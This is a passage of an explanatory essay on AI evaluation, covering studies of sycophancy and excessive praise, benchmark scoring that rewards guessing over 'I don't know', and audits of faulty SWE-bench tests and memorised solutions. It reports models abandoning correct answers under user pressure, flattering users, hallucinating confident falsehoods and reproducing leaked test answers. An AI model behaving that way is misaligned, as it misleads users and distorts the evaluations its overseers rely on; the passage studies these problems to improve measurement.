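Much of it may indeed be there before. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. As with InstructGPT, a base model learned first from example answers (instruction tuning) and then from preferences between answers (preference training). The researchers ran three benchmarks on each copy:

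- SycEval asks questions in mathematics and medicine and then objects to the model's answer. The score here is how often a model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.
- A 2022 test by Perez and colleagues has users describe their background and beliefs and then ask which of two positions the model supports. A neutral model would agree with the user half the time.
- ELEPHANT covers social sycophancy, mainly in requests for advice. It counts answers that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. Some of its prompts come from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

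| Benchmark | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
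| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of instruction tuning, every model had at least 92% of its score after preference training. On ELEPHANT, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of instruction tuning. OLMo's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

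On SycEval, by contrast, the base models score highest. Base models have not been trained in how to treat users, so their changes of answer may come more from a weak grasp of the subject or of conversation than from a tendency to please. The three benchmarks evidently measure different things.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity on agreeing and disagreeing answers to find a direction associated with agreement, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Instruction and preference examples activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. For each model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly all came from instruction tuning.

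However, comparing volumes probably understates the role of preference data, because preference training teaches a model the difference between two answers, while instruction tuning teaches it to imitate one. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. The measure is also less well supported for OLMo, whose answers became barely more sycophantic when the researchers artificially strengthened the direction.

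Human preferences may also have influenced the models before preference training, because larger commercial models that had already gone through such training generated a sizable part of the instruction data. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. If it is large, human preferences may have contributed to the sycophancy that appears during instruction tuning.

The results still fit Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts that preference training will increase agreement in some cases and reduce it in others, but they are harder to reconcile with the common claim that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do, and that developers should address it from the start of training. This is reasonable for the three models they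 tested, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. It doesn't rule out the thumbs-up reward as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o, since a reward added late in training can make an already agreeable model more sycophantic.

### Two faults in SycEval

Conclusions like these depend on the benchmarks. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that two details of the wording and layout of SycEval's prompts affected the results.

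SycEval's objections come in four strengths. The weakest only tells the model that it is wrong. The second adds a claim of expertise, the third an invented justification, and the strongest a fake citation. The benchmark presents them either before or after the model answers. On mathematics questions, its developers reported more sycophancy when the objection came first (61.75%) than when it came afterwards (56.52%), but they found no significant difference on medical questions.

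But a user who objects before the model answers has to name an alternative, because there is no answer yet to object to. At the two weakest strengths, a user who objects afterwards only asks whether the model is sure. The two versions therefore differ both in timing and in whether the user suggests an answer. Gupta and colleagues added a version in which the user objects afterwards and names an answer, and measured the effects of timing and of suggesting an answer separately. The figures show the change, in percentage points, in how often a model's final answer matched the one the user proposed.

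| Model and question format | Naming an answer | Objecting before instead of after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer in the objection had a large effect in every case. When both versions named an answer, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama followed the user less often if the objection came first, the opposite of SycEval's finding. In Llama's free-form answers, naming an answer added nearly 50 points at the two weakest levels of objection but only a few at the two strongest, where SycEval's objections already name one. This is what one would expect if naming an answer explained SycEval's finding.

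Following the user isn't always a fault, because in some of these tests the user suggested the right answer to a model that had got the question wrong. For Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, the rate of wrong-to-right switches rose from 13.8% to 42.4% when the user named an answer, while the rate of right-to-wrong switches fell from 2.0% to 1.0%, so the whole increase in switching came from the model accepting correct suggestions.

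The second fault concerns where a test places the instruction that tells a model how to format its answer for automatic grading. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers put an instruction to reply with a single letter either in the original question or in the user's later objection. On the same 36 questions, moving it from the objection to the question made Qwen2.5-3B give up correct answers 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The measured difference between the two models therefore shifted by almost 27 points.

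Each model's figure is uncertain because the test had only 36 questions, but the difference between the two models' shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.0059). The wording of the instruction also changed slightly when the researchers moved it. In a free-form test that avoided this problem, they moved SycEval's own instruction without changing its wording. Llama gave way 5.1 points less often, and Qwen3-4B showed practically no change.

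Gupta and colleagues suggest three checks for anyone who designs a sycophancy benchmark:

- When comparing objections at different times, make sure that either all of them name an answer or none do.
- Check where each instruction appears as well as what it says, because moving it can affect models differently.
- Report changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

The audit covers one benchmark and three small models, so the size of these effects in leading models is unknown. When Yang and colleagues used SycEval, they gave each copy of a model the same kind of objections and reported only changes from right to wrong, which satisfies the audit's third check. But if the position of an instruction affects two models differently, it may also affect two stages of the same model differently.

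### Where praise is excessive

Agreement tests also miss flattery that involves no disagreement about facts. A model can correct someone's mistake and still call the person brilliant. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured praise separately. They based their measure on the principle that the praise a person deserves depends on what that person has done and what would be expected of them. For example, warm praise for simple arithmetic suits a five-year-old but not an engineer.

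Their measure, SyPr, compares the praise in an answer, $P$, with the amount the situation warrants, $W$:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\,P-W), \qquad W = \alpha\,\text{logistic}\big(b_0+b_1(V-E)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the quality of the user's contribution and $E$ is the quality expected from that user. The researchers estimated $\alpha$, $b_0$ and $b_1$ from human judgements. They calculated the excess separately for praise of the person, their effort and their result, and combined the three in a weighted sum.

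Two of the researchers also judged 1,000 answers themselves. The share with excessive praise varied sharply by subject:

| Subject | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 2.8% | – |
| Meaningless but profound-sounding statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |

SyPr found the same division by subject in a larger set of answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash praised moral reasoning excessively in 67.7% of cases. The formula may explain some of the gap, because it gives full marks for quality to any correct answer in economics, chemistry or mathematics but rarely to an essay on a moral question. However, the gap also appears in the human judgements. A benchmark made of exam questions would have found almost no excessive praise in GPT-5.4.

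SyPr also matched human judgements better than existing methods. Given one answer that the researchers considered excessive and one that they did not, it ranked the excessive one higher about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for ELEPHANT's measures and 70% for GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge. This comparison favoured SyPr, which had learned from other judgements by the same people. When the judgements came from two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the method, SyPr's figure fell to 84%, compared with 71% for ELEPHANT's measures and 70% for the LLM judge. ELEPHANT measures validation, which is a different behaviour, so a developer who wants to detect both needs both tests.

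The models' praise depended little on what people had done. From the tenth of cases that deserved the least praise to the tenth that deserved the most, warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12 on SyPr's scale, while GPT-5.4's praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Most of the excess praise described ordinary contributions as unusually insightful or original. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message roughly doubled GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise, from 7.1% to 15.2%.

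## 2025–2026: Scoring rules that reward guessing

Benchmarks with answer keys avoid the problem of flattery, but most give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so an unsure model can gain points by guessing and can't lose any. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason language models still hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident, plausible falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. In April 2026, Nature published a revised version with a new experiment under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

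In one of their examples, from May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model trained only on true sentences will generally write some false ones, because some facts, such as birthdays, don't follow rules the way spelling does. A model trained on many obituaries learns that they usually give a date of birth. If it then writes about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text, good prediction still calls for a date, and with 365 to choose from, the date will nearly always be wrong.

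How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the items in a sample turned up only once, then roughly a fifth of new draws will be items that the sample missed. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

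$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of one-off facts among the $N$ training examples, $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which should be close to zero after pretraining. The third term matters more than the summary suggests. With a million examples it takes away 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed 20% shrinks to about 8%. With 100 million it takes away only 1.5.

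The proof extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a "fact" in that earlier framework is anything in the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer proof starts by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, and counts "I don't know" as valid.

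The bound on one-off facts doesn't explain every hallucination. Models also invent book and article references, although publications tend to appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The bound also applies only to models that are still calibrated as they were after pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so hallucination is not inevitable. The rest of the argument concerns why that training hasn't gone further.

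### Why accuracy favours a guess

Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better however small $p$ is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the preprint, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which succeeds one time in 365. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than one that abstains when unsure.

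The post also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI had released in 2024:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the Nature paper, and o4-mini again had the higher accuracy, at 20.6% to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. They then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. The older model's earlier lead had come from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about six more right, so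 the questions it had skipped before were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

SimpleQA's designers had tried to prevent accuracy from becoming the main score. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that gets as many right as it can without attempting those it isn't confident about. According to Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of a public library of benchmark code, the metrics include an F-score, the harmonic mean of two proportions: right answers among all questions, and right answers among attempted questions. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted, this works out as

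$$F = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

One more guess raises $F$ on average if its chance of being right is above $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 0.5 should guess whenever it is more than 25% sure, and a model with a score of 0.2 whenever it is more than 10% sure. This discourages wild guesses, but the threshold is lowest for the weakest models. Companies often quote plain accuracy instead of the F-score. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 as an example.

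### What ten benchmarks give for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to find out how common this kind of scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard (which stopped updating in 2025) each combine several existing benchmarks. The SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam leaderboards each cover a single benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

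| Scoring method | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a stored answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Both of the above | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Program checks whether the text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Code must pass tests | SWE-bench | None |
| LLM judge marks out of ten | WildBench | Partial |

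Even WildBench, which uses real conversations, may favour guessing. Under its instructions to the judge, an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the instructions, and a real judge might be more lenient.

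The survey is small, but it covers influential benchmarks. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The lack of credit for abstaining matters more on some benchmarks than on others. IFEval asks for things like a summary without commas, where a model has little reason to abstain. On SWE-bench, someone has to review every wrong patch, so a model that admits it has found no solution saves work but gets no credit.

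Some tests do reward models for not guessing. The BBQ benchmark, which measures social bias, for example describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell. HELM includes BBQ on its safety leaderboard but not on its main one.

Humanity's Last Exam also prompts models to state their confidence and reports a calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. This can reveal overconfidence, which The Decoder reported in every model tested on SimpleQA in 2024. But calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that invents every answer with 0% stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, and a model that is always right with 0% stated confidence has the worst possible calibration.

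### Error penalties and open rubrics

Exams for people have long dealt with guessing by subtracting marks. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams use such penalties or have used them, and so did earlier versions of the American SAT. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. This is better than abstaining when

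$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold $t$ of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold.) Ordinary accuracy has no penalty ($L = 0$), so the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right, while model B answers only 60 and gets 45 right.

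| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | −100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −400 | −90 |

B overtakes A once the penalty exceeds only 1/7, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%. If A does as well as B on the 60 questions that both answer, it gets just 5 of the other 40 right, also 12.5%. A's extra answers are therefore worth having only to someone willing to accept seven wrong answers for each right one. At $L = 3$, B scores the same as a model that answers nothing, because 75% of its answers are right and the threshold is also 75%.

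A benchmark can get the same effect by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors, giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-L$, so at any one threshold the two versions rank models identically. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward because it is easier to understand. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

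Penalties for errors are much older than language models, but researchers have usually applied them after the model has answered. A model that doesn't know whether it will lose zero or nine points for an error can't respond well to both cases, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the hidden penalty. Kalai and colleagues' first addition is that the model should know the penalty before it answers. An open-rubric question states how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored, so the same model can guess freely at $L = 0$, hold back at $L = 9$ and do well at both.

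Their second proposal is to put open rubrics into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Separate hallucination tests have existed for years, but a developer gains little from doing well on one if the caution it rewards lowers the model's scores on a dozen better-known tests.

### The SimpleQA experiment

For the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a change of scoring would make a method for reducing hallucinations look attractive. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The documentation for the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The method was a simple consistency check:

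1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and decides whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the first answer stands. If they don't, the output is "I don't know".

The check is based on the idea that a model will repeat a date it has learned, but will probably give a different one next time if it guessed. The researchers ran the models with and without the check, first on the plain questions (a closed rubric) and then with the scoring rule added to each question. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

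The table shows results per 100 questions, without and with the check. The numbers of wrong answers follow from the published scores, because a model's score at $L = 1$ is its number of right answers minus its number of wrong ones.

| Model | Right, closed rubric | Wrong, closed rubric | Score, open rubric, $L=0$ | Score, open rubric, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
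| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Under the closed rubric, the check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some of every model's right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

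The penalty alone would have been enough to change the developer's decision. When the researchers rescored the closed-rubric answers with $L = 1$, the check raised GPT-5 from 5 points to 28 and Grok 4 from 2 to 21. These gains were larger than those from the check when the rule was stated. Stating the rule also helped by letting the models adjust on their own. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 18 when told the penalty and 5 when not told, while Grok 4 scored 22 when told and 2 when not.

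At $L = 0$, the instructions told models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This unsurprisingly raised accuracy a little, but it doesn't show that the original check can improve accuracy.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at $L = 3$ means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer, after being told that answering would raise its expected score only if its chance of being right was above 75%. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. SimpleQA may make this overconfidence look worse than it is in everyday use because, as Epoch AI's *SimpleQA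 Verified* notes, its designers selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4. Questions that one model gets wrong are likely to include many with a tempting wrong answer.

The experiment is convincing evidence about incentives. Scoring by accuracy penalises a check that removes many more errors than right answers, while adding a modest penalty for errors rewards it. It is much weaker evidence about training, because the check is external to the model and nobody trained a model. To show that accuracy benchmarks cause hallucination, someone would have to train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare them in ordinary conversations.

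The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe is real, but some evidence suggests that developers can resist it when they care enough about errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues themselves say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Both happened while most of the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

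### Leaderboards that already subtract errors

The best-known test of this kind is probably AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its difficult factual questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the $L = 1$ rule on a scale from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for this rule.

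When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's models ranked high because of their low hallucination rate. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that Gemini 3 Pro Preview then took the lead with a score of 13, and that only five models scored above zero.

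In October 2026 the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 comes first with 68%. The published scores are enough to work out roughly how each model's answers divide:

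| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (original version) | 54% | 40% | 6% | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

The two Gemini models were tested on different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison is only approximate, but most of the 41-point rise clearly comes from fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon abstains or gives a partial answer where the older model guessed. One would expect this change if developers had started to care about scores that count errors, though Google may have had other reasons for it.

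By these figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. At a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Used alone, this measure has the opposite fault to accuracy, because a model can get a perfect rate by never answering. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the site, at 1%. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it is not among the top three models by overall score.

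Some other evaluations now also penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a similar score of right answers minus wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark for legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for a well-written fabrication, but a model that admits it can't finish the task also gets no credit.

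A benchmark that penalises errors has an open rubric only if the prompt states the penalty. Artificial Analysis still lists two older tests, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, alongside newer ones. Kalai and colleagues found that neither GPQA nor Humanity's Last Exam gives credit for "I don't know".

### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics have the advantage of resembling real conversations, in which users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model has to infer that the question is more serious than one about an obscure acronym. A model trained on open rubrics might learn to be careful only when the prompt explains the scoring.

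This seems to me the most serious objection.

 

The gap between GPT-5's scores with and without a stated penalty shows how much its caution can depend on the instructions. Companies can reduce the problem in their own products by putting a confidence threshold in the system prompt, which the preprint allows for. For cases where no threshold is stated, a benchmark could hide the penalty but vary it with the situation, making it high for questions about drug doses, for example, and low for film trivia. This would test whether a model can judge the stakes, but somebody would have to decide how heavily to penalise each mistake.

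Penalties can also make models too cautious. With the closed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 left about 33% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. When the instructions told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it could have correctly answered about 9% more of the questions under the closed rubric. If it then answered nearly everything, a little over a quarter of its extra guesses were right. A student looking for a lead to check might want those guesses, but a pharmacist would not. Testing at $L = 0$ as well as at higher penalties reveals this caution, because a model that abstains out of habit misses points it could have earned by guessing at $L = 0$.

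No single penalty suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues recommend testing at several. They suggest that with the threshold stated, one model may be best at all of them. If not, a leaderboard has to combine the results into one number, and the two forms of the scoring rule, which are equivalent at any single penalty, can then produce different rankings. Averaging scores with error penalties gives the results at $L = 9$ ten times as much weight, relative to those at $L = 0$, as averaging scores with abstention rewards does. Two leaderboards could therefore use the same answers and thresholds but rank different models first. Publishing the score at each penalty would avoid this.

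Many good answers don't fit the categories of right, wrong or abstention. A model can say "probably 1923, but check", give the decade instead of the year, or ask which of two people the user means. Kalai and colleagues call these three categories a "false trichotomy" but defend them as better than just right and wrong. Long answers are even harder to classify, because the framework counts a biography with one false date as an error, just like one that is entirely made up. A strict penalty for errors would push models towards short, vague biographies, because these have fewer statements to get wrong.

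Finally, changing the benchmarks would not change how people rate answers. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study penalised refusals more than factual errors, so a reward model trained on such ratings would still give a higher score to a confident guess than to "I don't know", even if every benchmark with an answer key subtracted points for mistakes.

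## 2026: Faulty questions, faulty tests and the effect of the test set-up

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the benchmark grades answers correctly. In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks found errors in a large share of their tasks. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of software-engineering tasks, and the research organisation Epoch AI audited its own FrontierMath.

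### What wrong answer keys do to a ranking

Mistakes in answer keys are older than language models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and crowd workers confirmed 54% of these as errors. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the ImageNet set that most people used for testing. Yet correcting or removing the wrong labels in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, did not change the models' ranking.

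A little algebra shows when a ranking survives such errors. Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong key, $q$ a model's accuracy on the sound items, and $r$ the share of faulty items on which its answer happens to match the wrong key. Its score is

$$S = (1-e)\,q + e\,r$$

A model that never reproduces a wrong key has $r = 0$ and can't score above $1-e$, so if 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model gets 90%. If every model has the same $r$, the errors squeeze the scores together but leave the order alone. The order can change when $r$ differs between models. Model B overtakes a more accurate model A when

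$$q_A - q_B < \frac{e}{1-e}\,(r_B - r_A)$$

Suppose B matches the key on faulty items at a rate 20 percentage points higher than A does. If 6% of the items are faulty, B can score 1.3 points lower than A on the sound items and still tie overall. If 30% are faulty, it can score 8.6 points lower. B might match wrong keys because it saw them in training, because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, or by luck.

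Errors in a benchmark also matter more as models improve. When the best model solves half of the items, most of its failures are probably real mistakes by the model, but once it solves nearly all the sound items, most of the remaining failures come from faults in the benchmark.

### How SWE-bench grades a code fix

SWE-bench, published in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects' developers had already dealt with each request, and the benchmark reuses the tests that came with their solution. Grading works as follows:

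1. The model receives the text of the request and the project's code as it was before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The model changes the code.
3. A program runs the tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed.
4. The program also runs tests that already passed, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.
5. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

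Running the code is a stricter check than asking an LLM judge, and in principle the model's solution doesn't have to resemble the original. But the developers wrote their tests to check one particular change, so a different correct change may fail them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls a test narrow if it requires a code detail that the request doesn't mention.

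One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function with that name fails with an import error before any test runs.

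OpenAI calls a test wide if it checks for things that the request doesn't mention. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three separate problems, and the tests cover all three. Models receive a description of only one, so they often fix that problem correctly but still fail the tests.

### The screening of 2024 and the audit of 2026

OpenAI knew about such faults in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers soon made the Verified score a standard part of launch announcements.

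By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown. It examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other defects.

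The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had picked as the most likely to be faulty. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, the audit would mostly find tests that reject correct work. It was likely to miss tests that accept incomplete work, since o3 would usually have passed those.

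### Memorised solutions

The ceiling of 83.6% is not a strict limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the request doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django, the web framework used in the problem, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. Django's code and release notes are public, so they were available as training text. Researchers call it contamination when test material gets into a model's training data.

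OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 knew the solution and had 15 turns to vary its approach. A judge model recorded how much specific information the tested model revealed, and in the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the request for at least some problems. Gemini did so given only a problem's ID number, and Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word.

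This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the test, but OpenAI did not say how many problems each model had memorised or how much this raised its score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites an earlier attempt to measure the effect, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) reported that performance on two older coding benchmarks differed by 32–62.5% between the problems most and least similar to training data. That comparison may overstate the effect of exposure, since problems that resemble a lot of existing code may be easier anyway.

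Memorisation does the most harm when tests are narrow, because remembering the name of a function may then be the only reliable way to pass. On a sound problem, remembering the original fix saves a model some work that it might have managed anyway. In the formula above, memorisation raises $r$, so the faulty items start to reward memory rather than skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too. It competes with those developers, and it chose which problems to audit based on its own model's failures. But its examples are easy to check against the public code, and it reported memorisation by its own models as well as its rivals'. A more practical weakness is that others cannot use the audit to rescore models without the faulty problems, because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI never published its verdict on each problem.

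### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorisation on it. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

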